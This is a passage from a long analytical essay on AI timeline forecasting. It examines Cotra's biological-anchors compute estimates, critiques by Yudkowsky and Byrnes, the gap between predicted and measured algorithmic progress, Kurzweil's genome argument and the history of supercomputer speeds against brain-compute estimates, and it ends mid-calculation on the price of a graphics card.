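where F is the running compute, H the horizon in seconds and P the number of parameters. The size of the network counts twice, because a larger one costs more to run and needs more examples. If F and P both rise tenfold, training costs about 63 times as much.

Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She guessed that it would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP/s. Since people take hours to learn a game well, she set the horizon at one hour:

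10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 2020 prices this would have cost about $200 million. She thought the cost could explain why nobody had built such a network.

Cotra was least sure about the horizon. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked at once, so its horizon may be about a second. Finding out which of two similar models is better at learning a new profession could take months. Cotra suspected that machines would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She also suspected that natural selection had tuned this ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training might need equally slow tests.

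There were also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. A model could imitate experts, or people could reward it for each sensible step without waiting for the final result. A long piece of reasoning might also consist of short steps that the model could learn separately. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computing power used in training.

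### The six anchors

Cotra allowed for these possibilities by making three estimates for neural networks, with horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year. She added three estimates based directly on biology. For each of the six anchors, the table gives her median estimate, assuming the algorithms of 2020, and the probability she assigned to that anchor's distribution being roughly right.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
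|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, with adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

She used a range of values for every factor, so her medians differ from what the formula gives with the central values. For the short horizon, the central values give about 2 × 10^32, twenty times her median.

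The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched for compact instructions for growing a brain, rather than specifying each synapse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra assumed 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. She assumed a horizon of one to 32 years because selection works over generations. She doubted that researchers could soon design a network that did so much computing with so few parameters. She thought it more plausible that the genome indicates how much a network has to learn from long experience, and that the network learns the rest from short examples.

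The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the lifetime sum. Cotra multiplied the sum by about 1,000 because machines learned much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years. Babies may also be born with knowledge of faces, language and physical objects, which a machine would have to get in some other way.

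The remaining factor of ten came from an argument about markets. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and large companies could easily have spent a hundred times as much. Cotra reasoned that if that had been enough for transformative AI, somebody would probably have built it. She ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27.

The weights are personal judgments. The economist David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach to the competing models. Averaging the models lets Cotra show how uncertain she was. But they contradict one another about how machines will learn, and the middle of the average depends heavily on how much one believes each model.

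### From a requirement to a date

Cotra turned the requirement into a date by forecasting how fast the price of computing would fall, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much somebody would pay for one training run. A system becomes possible in the first year when the largest affordable run meets that year's requirement. If even the evolution anchor was too low, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

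*Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), a long review of Cotra's report, gives the model's results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. When Cotra released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had concentrated on the structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from about 15 to 35 per cent. She had lowered the bar to a system that could automate AI research, since this might quickly lead to the other capabilities. She also thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to include AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved its median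 from 2053 to 2043.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that correcting the inputs was pointless. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses is almost no help in predicting when engineers will build human-level AI. He pointed out that nobody would predict that AI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with the 20 watts that a brain uses. Even if operations per second are more relevant to intelligence than watts, a forecaster still needs to know how efficiently the machine will use them, and that depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

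*The bio anchors forecast* quotes a summary by the researcher Adam Shimi, who describes evolution and human research as two paths through the space of possible designs. Anyone using one path to predict the other has to show that they are connected. People, unlike evolution, can understand why something works and use that insight elsewhere.

Yudkowsky separately argued, based on his own view of AI, that Cotra's dates were too late. He reasoned that researchers would keep looking for better methods, and that if the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s, they would probably find something faster first.

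Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the model. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. If existing methods would work with enough computing power, the year when that much becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and new ideas could bring it forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply in his dialogue and didn't accept that the estimate was a reliable upper limit, because builders who don't understand intelligence might waste far more computation than biology did.

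Another reply is that the two paths aren't independent. Engineers know that brains exist and have copied some of their features, including learning by adjusting the connections in a network.

Yudkowsky was right that the anchors can't supply a date on their own, but it seems too strong to say that they carry no information. If Carlsmith's figure is about right, every human upbringing shows that 10^24 FLOP is enough to educate a mind that starts in the right state. Like Carlsmith's bridge, this is evidence about what is possible, not about when anyone will find the right starting state.

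### Taking the lifetime figure seriously

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thought that 5 per cent was far too little weight for the lifetime anchor. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he considered what would happen if researchers worked out the brain's learning algorithms and wrote similar ones for a computer. The resulting program should learn about as efficiently as a person does, so its training would take something like 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 needed far more text than a person, but that would be irrelevant because GPT-3 learned in a different way. Byrnes noted that 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, which is extremely cheap for a system that could transform the world.

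Cotra's market argument has little force against this version of the lifetime anchor. A company with $10 million could not have bought a training run for an algorithm that nobody knew. Trial and error would raise the cost, but even a thousand complete attempts would take only 10^27 FLOP. (They need not take 32 years each, because a faster computer could run the simulated upbringing at many times human speed.)

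The harder question is whether anybody will find the algorithm. In Byrnes's argument, knowledge of how the brain learns replaces most of the computing, as McCarthy would have expected. Researchers can't yet emulate a worm, so they may be a long way from having that knowledge. His estimate also leaves open how much evolution contributes to a baby's brain. A learner without the right inborn drives and starting connections might learn much less from the same amount of computation.

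### What training runs have used

Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth or slightly more of the lifetime sum. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 by outside estimates, or 20 times the lifetime sum. Cotra's formula gave the same figure for learning video games. The largest published estimate for any model by late 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime sum.

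The medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34, is still 60 million times larger than that. However, the comparison understates how far training has come, because Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms. If better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, as later data suggest, five years of progress are worth a factor of about 240:

5 × 10^26 × 240 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency.

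This is above the lifetime anchor, even after Cotra's adjustments, but only about one-eightieth of the short-horizon anchor. With her own forecast of algorithmic progress, about 30 per cent a year, the same run is equivalent to only 2 × 10^27, which is below both anchors.

GPT-4 could not do everything a typical person can, so 20 lifetimes of computing were not enough with the methods of 2023. That supports Cotra's decision to raise the lifetime figure for ordinary neural networks. It isn't evidence against Byrnes, since nobody has yet trained a system that learns the way a brain does.

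### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked much too late to most forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander looked for the mistake using John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's version of the model with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and AI. The important quantity is effective compute, the computing power in the largest training runs adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

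The forecasts were fairly close on spending and on the price of computing, but did not account for companies running training for longer. The biggest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the predicted 30 per cent. Measured in orders of magnitude, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the forecast and actual growth rates.

A simple projection shows how much the growth rate matters. The table starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and gives the year when effective compute would reach each anchor if it grew at a constant rate.

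| Anchor | Growth of 3.6-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, with adjustments | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2038 |

Cotra expected growth to slow down, since spending can't outpace the economy forever, so her median was later than most of the dates in the middle column. The later dates in the last column are unrealistic for the same reason. Reaching the evolution anchor by 2038 would require a training run several billion times larger than GPT-3's, even after improvements in algorithms. But the table agrees fairly well with Crox, who put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

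Alexander concluded that the dispute over anchors had mattered much less than it seemed to at the time. He argued that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. He thought this might be either the method working as intended or good luck. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that estimating the requirement is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

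The table partly supports Alexander, since faster growth brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten years. But even at the faster rate, the dates for the lifetime and long-horizon anchors are still ten years apart. That is a large difference when the lifetime date has already passed, and nobody can yet say which anchor was closest.

Alexander also thought that recent evidence had ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He cited measurements by METR, an organisation that found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had risen from seconds to many hours. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR's is the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. If models have learned to do long tasks from mostly short examples, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

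Other estimates of the requirement have been broadly similar. Matthew Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) estimated 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. Threefold improvements each year for three years would reduce Cotra's medium-horizon figure to about 10^33. Both figures extrapolate from existing systems to one that nobody had built, so their closeness doesn't show that either is right.

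Yudkowsky was more accurate about dates than about the reason for them. He had expected a new paradigm, but Alexander found no change that fundamental by 2026. Progress had come mainly from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. The closest thing to an exception was the use of extra computing power while a model works on a problem, which became important in 2024.

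Cotra had described her forecast of algorithmic progress as the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers could not optimise directly for a system they had never built. Even without that adjustment, she would have expected efficiency to improve by only about 68 per cent a year. Marius Hobbhahn, another researcher who reviewed the model, complained that it used a single value for this rate where it needed a range. The model did use a range for the training requirement, spread over more than twenty orders of magnitude.

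## How much algorithmic knowledge is needed

Cotra's largest error was in estimating how fast researchers would find better algorithms. She didn't estimate how many ideas they still had to find, and nobody can count undiscovered ideas. But the length of the human genome suggests how long a complete description of a learning machine would have to be, because the genome produces a brain that can learn whatever people know.

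### The genome argument

The genome is a sequence of about 3 billion pairs of chemical units called bases. There are four possibilities at each position, which take two bits to record, so the whole sequence takes

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes.

Kurzweil argues that the brain's design must fit in the genome. The biologist PZ Myers quotes a report of Kurzweil's calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil rounds the genome to 800 million bytes, compresses it to 50 million by removing repetition, and assigns half of that to the brain. Those 25 million bytes come to about a million lines of code. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines.

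The wiring of an adult brain contains far more information than that. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil estimated that it holds a million times the information in the genome. He explained that the genome specifies processes that start with considerable randomness, and experience then organises the connections. The design can also be short because much of it repeats. By his count, one module of four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum.

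The figure of 25 million bytes is questionable. In 2001 Kurzweil gave 23 million for the entire genome, not just the brain's share. Removing repetition can't shrink the genome nearly that much, because mutations have made the repeated stretches differ, and even specialised compression programs save only about a fifth. Leaving out DNA that seems to do nothing shrinks it more. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8.2 per cent of the genome, which would be some 60 megabytes. But the argument doesn't depend on compression, since even the full 750 megabytes would fit easily on a phone.

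### What biologists objected to

Myers replied that the genome is data and the program is the development of the whole organism. Genes make cells respond to their surroundings and to each other, and a brain forms through billions of these interactions. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would count as about 12 bytes. Biologists had to learn what it does by experiment, because its effects depend on several other proteins.

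This would be a strong objection to a plan to work out the brain from its DNA, but Kurzweil answered that he had no such plan. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both men agreed on the need to examine the brain itself. They still disagreed about whether the size of the genome limits the brain's complexity. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compared Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that Microsoft Word must be simple, when even a perfect copy of the processor would not include any software.

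The comparison supports Kurzweil fairly well if he meant a newborn's mind, because a processor's design is separate from the programs that people later run on it, and a builder who had the design could get the rest by training. It weakens his case if he meant an adult mind, which contains a lifetime of learning.

Myers also pointed out that every large cortical neuron has its own shape and connections, and that the genome doesn't specify them. In that case they must come from chance or from the neuron's surroundings and history. A program can imitate chance with random numbers and can learn from experience. The egg cell and the womb also contribute, but probably not enough to make a description of the newborn brain much longer.

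So the genome argument still holds for length, in that the features all healthy newborn brains share probably don't need a description much longer than the genome. But even a short description may take a lot of computation to use. The genome can be short partly because physics and chemistry determine so much of how a brain develops, and a computer would have to simulate those processes or find a shortcut. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a brain molecule by molecule would take about 10^43 FLOP/s.

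A description of only 25 million bytes can still be hard to find, because there are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of that length and nearly all of them do nothing useful.

### Is scale enough?

If the initial design is short, researchers might already have most of it. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave a well-known reason to keep the design short. He argued that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s, and these later gave way to neural networks with even less built-in knowledge.

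Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning. Cyc is an obvious example of the approach he was warning against. But his essay doesn't claim that the learning methods of 2019, or of today, are good enough.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes much closer to claiming that. In February 2026 he told Patel, in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017. He thinks clever new techniques matter little compared with the amount of computing, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working as systems grow, and precautions to keep the arithmetic stable. He was 90 per cent confident that this would produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

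Amodei said he couldn't fully explain why language models need trillions of words when people learn from far fewer. He suggested that training a model partly does what evolution did for people, since a model, unlike a baby, starts from random numbers. He guessed that the puzzle wouldn't matter in practice.

Sutton thinks algorithmic knowledge does matter. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that language models are both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computing but depend on a limited supply of text written by people. He estimated that language is about a quarter of intelligence, and summed up his position as "You need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale.

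Sutton thinks the main missing piece is learning that continues after training. A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. Updating them after every new example tends to overwrite what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own rate of change, so that most barely move, and regularly adding new random units so that the network can keep learning. He and his former student Khurram Javed also think AI needs a way to form its own abstractions and plan with them.

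Steven Byrnes, who gave the lifetime anchor much more weight than Cotra did, expects a bigger break with current methods. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He relies on the genome argument and on the cortex, which he describes as roughly one learning algorithm repeated in 100 million similar units. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Elsewhere he argues that this algorithm works with inborn drives, such as hunger and social feelings, produced by circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Under his theory, builders therefore need to know both how the cortex learns and what rewards it.

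Among other critics, Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, wants machines to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and to use that knowledge to plan. The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. His proposal is the closest to McCarthy's programme and would probably require the most hand-written knowledge.

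An obvious objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. He replies that mathematicians haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that important ideas can look simple in hindsight. This is a fair answer, but it shows only that such an algorithm could exist without having been found. The cortex is better evidence that one does exist, though it doesn't show that machines need the same one.

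Performance so far favours Amodei, because AI systems have kept improving without any change as fundamental as the ones his critics want. But Amodei and Sutton both have money at stake, and Sutton and Javed have started a company to build their alternative. A missing idea might also only make progress more expensive rather than stop it, because companies can make up for it with more data and computing, which is roughly what Byrnes says they are doing now.

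### What language models show

Language models make it possible to compare the software people wrote with the software that training produced. The programmer Andrej Karpathy published nanoGPT, which defines a language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it in about 300 more. This code can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It relies on a large library for the arithmetic, but Karpathy later wrote a version of about 1,000 lines that needs no such library.

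GPT-3 has nearly the same design, with larger settings. It has 175 billion parameters, or 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The two 300-line files take up about 30 kilobytes, so the learned part is more than ten million times the size of the written part. (A company also needs a great deal of code to spread the training over thousands of processors, but that code contains little about intelligence.)

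Turing was right, then, that the mechanism could be small and the rest could be blank sheets. He seems to have been too optimistic about the number of sheets. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen held five-minute imitation games in which judges took Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, for the human 56 per cent of the time. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up

405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits,

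about 6,500 times Turing's estimate of 10^9. At his rate of a thousand digits a day, writing that much by hand would take 18 million person-years. This doesn't refute his estimate, because a much smaller program might do as well. But it suggests that his sixty programmers could not have finished the job by the route that eventually worked.

Turing also hoped that teaching the machine would take about as much effort as teaching a child. Engineers now spend little effort on each fact a model learns, but models learn from text that people had already written. Companies also build practice environments in which models learn to use spreadsheets or browse the web. Patel suggested to Amodei that a system with the core of human learning shouldn't need such environments. Amodei answered that the aim was to train models on a wide enough variety of tasks that they could handle ones they had never practised,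 as had happened earlier with training on text.

The code's short length doesn't show how hard it was to discover, since researchers tried and abandoned many other designs over several decades. Nor does it show that no more ideas are needed. Kurzweil's estimate of 25 million bytes is about 800 times the size of nanoGPT. Much of that surely concerns breathing, reflexes and other things a machine doesn't need, but the rest could still include many ideas that nobody has had yet.

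### How knowledge replaces computing

Chess shows how knowledge can reduce the need for computing power. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level score while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. McCarthy had expected better understanding to reduce computing needs in this way. But brute force succeeded first, as Sutton would have predicted, with Deep Blue twelve years before Pocket Fritz 4.

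Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of such savings for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold rise in efficiency each year, usually rounded to threefold.

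Later estimates are higher. In 2025, another group led by Ho put many benchmarks on a common scale and got roughly sixfold a year. The same year, Aaron Scher looked at how quickly cheaper models catch up with the abilities of earlier ones and argued that the rate might be as high as sixtyfold. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up is easier than reaching a new ability, because developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Better data also counts as an algorithmic improvement in such estimates, even if the training program hasn't changed.

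Small differences in the yearly rate become enormous when they compound. Suppose that a system needs 10^27 FLOP to train and the computer delivers 10^18 FLOP/s. Training takes 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. If efficiency triples every year, then after five years the requirement has fallen by a factor of

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243,

and the same computer can do the job in 48 days. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, including the two ends of Ho and colleagues' interval.

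| Yearly gain in efficiency | Reduction after five years | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 20 | 1.6 years |
| 3-fold | 243 | 48 days |
| 5.3-fold | 4,100 | 2.8 days |
| 6-fold | 7,800 | 36 hours |
| 60-fold | 780 million | 1.3 seconds |

The last row is absurd, which suggests that the sixtyfold rate does not hold over five years, even if it is right for one.

Researchers also dispute whether these gains apply to computers of every size. Ho and colleagues' method implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main innovations on small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold improvement. They estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested would add less than another tenfold, which leaves more than 99 per cent of the supposed gain unexplained.

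They found most of the rest by varying the size of the training runs. The transformer, the design behind current language models, has a modest advantage over the older LSTM network in small runs, but its advantage grows with the amount of computing. By extrapolating to large runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change to transformers.

If they are right, much of the algorithmic progress since 2012 has been in learning to use big computers well. A researcher with a small computer would have gained less than a hundredfold in eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. This fits Sutton's lesson, but it also means that it is risky to assume better algorithms will keep lowering the requirement until human-level AI needs only a small machine. However, their result concerns known innovations, and a new kind of algorithm could behave differently.

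### Would a small computer be enough?

Yudkowsky has made the strongest claim about how far algorithmic knowledge could replace hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a mind of human ability and speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could do the same on a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after a hundred or a thousand years.

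A 286 executed one to three million instructions per second, hundreds of times fewer than Moravec thought necessary to match the retina alone. That is too slow for normal vision, but blind people are no less intelligent than sighted people. Byrnes's objection about memory is harder to answer. The chip could address only 16 megabytes, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge a complicated world requires. That is less than a seventh of what Turing allowed for the imitation game, and less than the 25 million bytes Kurzweil allowed for the design of a brain before it learns anything.

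Byrnes is more moderate, giving a 75 per cent chance that a single 2023 gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed. He sets a high bar for "human-level", a system that could do science as well as John von Neumann, but he allows about three years for people to refine the program after they learn how to make one.

His estimate starts from Carlsmith's. He takes the low end of several ranges (10^14 synapses, at most one signal per second and one operation per signal) and gets an upper limit of 10^14 FLOP/s. The card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He then expects to save perhaps another factor of 100, because a program could carry out the brain's learning algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He admits he has no justification for that factor.

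He draws an analogy to video games. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly took a 3,000-megahertz computer, a thousand times the original speed. But in the 1990s people played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines, about eight times the original speed, using less faithful software that copied only what mattered. The programmers knew what a game was supposed to do, however, and nobody knows that about most of the brain.

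More surprisingly, he estimates that the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He bases this on guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge would compress to 10^10 bits. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his probabilities the same, although 100 gigabytes is about four times what the card's own memory can hold.

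A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that signals in the brain are sparse, whereas graphics processors are built for dense blocks of arithmetic. This could matter because a program that fetched one byte for each of 10^14 signals a second would need roughly a hundred times the card's memory bandwidth. Jacob Cannell, another researcher, thought that training such a system would take about a thousand cards because of memory rather than arithmetic. Byrnes could reply that a better program wouldn't need to store or fetch anything for each synapse, but nobody has written that program.

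Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a much higher requirement than Byrnes did. When he wrote, their median estimate was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after the first demonstration of one, even though their definition of human-level was easier to meet than his. Sutton and Javed are closer to Byrnes. They hope to run a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts within five to ten years, though Javed concedes that today's memory chips would probably use more power than that just to store the parameters.

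In 2025 Byrnes extended his claim to training, which he also expects to need only about one gaming card. If his extra factor of 100 is right, the card could run the learner about 80 times faster than human speed and complete a 20-year upbringing in three months. Without that factor, a developer would need dozens of cards to train the system that quickly, which is still very little hardware compared with what companies use for language models.

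Chess is some evidence that the right program could need little computation. Christiano has argued that a computation far smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than a person, and that science may also use human brains inefficiently, though less so than chess does. Natural selection never optimised the brain for either. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and programmers had decades of strong but inefficient programs to improve on. Byrnes thinks that if his estimate is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will never find some principle that makes the brain so efficient, and will build human-level AI without it on much larger machines.

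## When computers reached the estimated power

Nobody can test Byrnes's claim about a gaming card until somebody writes the program. The older hardware forecasts are easier to check because Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis all said roughly when computers would match their estimates of the brain's computing power, and most of those dates have passed.

### The fastest computers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a very large set of simultaneous equations with 64-bit numbers. IBM's BlueGene/L was the first to pass 10^14 FLOP/s, in the June 2005 list, and IBM's Roadrunner was the first to pass 10^15, in the June 2008 list. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in the November 2011 list, and the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 in the June 2022 list.

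| Line crossed | Computer | Date of list | Measured FLOP/s | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | BlueGene/L | June 2005 | 1.37 × 10^14 | 0.7 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.03 × 10^15 | 2.3 |
| 10^16 | K computer | November 2011 | 1.05 × 10^16 | 12.7 |
| 10^18 | Frontier | June 2022 | 1.10 × 10^18 | 21 |

Supercomputers passed Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s twelve years before he published it, but they needed far more electricity than a brain does. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is about a thousand times as energy-efficient as Frontier.

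The first two tenfold increases took about three years each, but the next hundredfold increase took more than ten. Growth has since slowed further. A Chinese machine, LineShine, took the lead in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, only twice Frontier's speed four years earlier. It was still first in November, when the list had fewer new machines than ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) explains that most new hardware now goes to AI data centres.

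These speeds depend heavily on the test. Frontier reached 6.86 × 10^18 when it could use numbers shorter than 64 bits for part of the work, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022), and a model of the brain probably doesn't need 64-bit precision. But LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10^16, a hundredth of its headline speed, on a second benchmark that spends most of its time fetching data from memory. Simulating neurons is more like the second test, because it also consists largely of moving data.

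### The supercomputer forecasts

Moravec's forecasts for supercomputers were good. In 2004 he recalled that by the end of the 1970s he had expected a supercomputer to have the necessary power in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories did. His estimate for the brain was then 10^12 operations per second, and Sandia, one of those laboratories, had a machine that fast by the end of 1996. In 1998, when his estimate was 10^14, he wrote that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of it and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough. Supercomputers reached 10^14 in 2005, and Roadrunner reached ten times that in 2008.

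Late in 2005, when BlueGene/L had doubled in size again and reached 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that the computer was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. This implies that the brain runs at about 10^14 FLOP/s, which matches Moravec's estimate.

Kurzweil was too optimistic when he wrote in his 1999 book that he expected a supercomputer to match one human brain by 2009. He estimated that this would take 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The fastest machine of 2009 reached less than a tenth of that number in FLOP/s, and no machine reached all of it until 2013.

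Whether de Garis was right about 2008 depends on the unit. De Garis wrote early that year that the top supercomputers were close to 10^16 bits per second. BlueGene/L still led the list, with 4.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is a twentieth of 10^16 if one treats a bit as a FLOP. But each of its numbers had 64 bits, and

4.8 × 10^14 × 64 ≈ 3 × 10^16 bits per second,

which is three times his figure for the brain. "Close" seems a fair description of something between those two answers.

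### What machines could do at the time

BlueGene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005, the same year a car built at Stanford drove itself across about 130 miles of desert. In 2008, a few months after Roadrunner passed 10^15, the Go program MoGo beat a professional, but it needed a head start of nine stones. In 2011 IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* on a computer that ran at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. None of these systems could hold a general conversation. GPT-3 could hold a passable one in 2020, nine years after the K computer passed 10^16, and ChatGPT made such conversations common from the end of 2022.

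The record-breaking supercomputers were used mainly for work other than AI. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* explains that BlueGene/L helped to maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions. Roadrunner was also mainly for weapons research, with some time left for research on the human genome and the weather, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Supercomputer Roadrunner Takes Petaflops Hurdle* (2008). So one might object that nobody tried to use these machines for human-level AI.

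But we can now work out what it could have done with the right program. To produce a token, GPT-3 needs about two operations for each of its 175 billion parameters, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. BlueGene/L in June 2005 could therefore have produced

1.37 × 10^14 ÷ 3.5 × 10^11 ≈ 390 tokens per second.

Even if it had wasted 99 per cent of its speed on moving data, it could have written about as fast as a person talks. The K computer could probably have trained GPT-3 too, though training would have taken nearly a year at full speed and probably several years in practice. In 2005 people lacked the trained model, and in 2011 they still lacked the design, because researchers didn't publish the transformer until 2017. This is strong evidence that hardware at the estimated level isn't enough.

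It is weaker evidence that hardware was unimportant, because GPT-3 came after years of experiments by people who had powerful processors to themselves. No weapons laboratory would have lent out its best machine for thousands of experiments that might fail.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer for human-level AI, because he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine imitating one person when millions of people were available inexpensively. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

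Prices in late 2026 make it possible to check. In a Black Friday sale, Nvidia's RTX 5070 Ti graphics card cost $1,199, according to Tom's Hardware's *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (2026). The card has 8,960 cores, and each can do a multiplication and an addition about 2.45 billion times a second:

8,960 × 2 × 2.45 × 10^9 = 4.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

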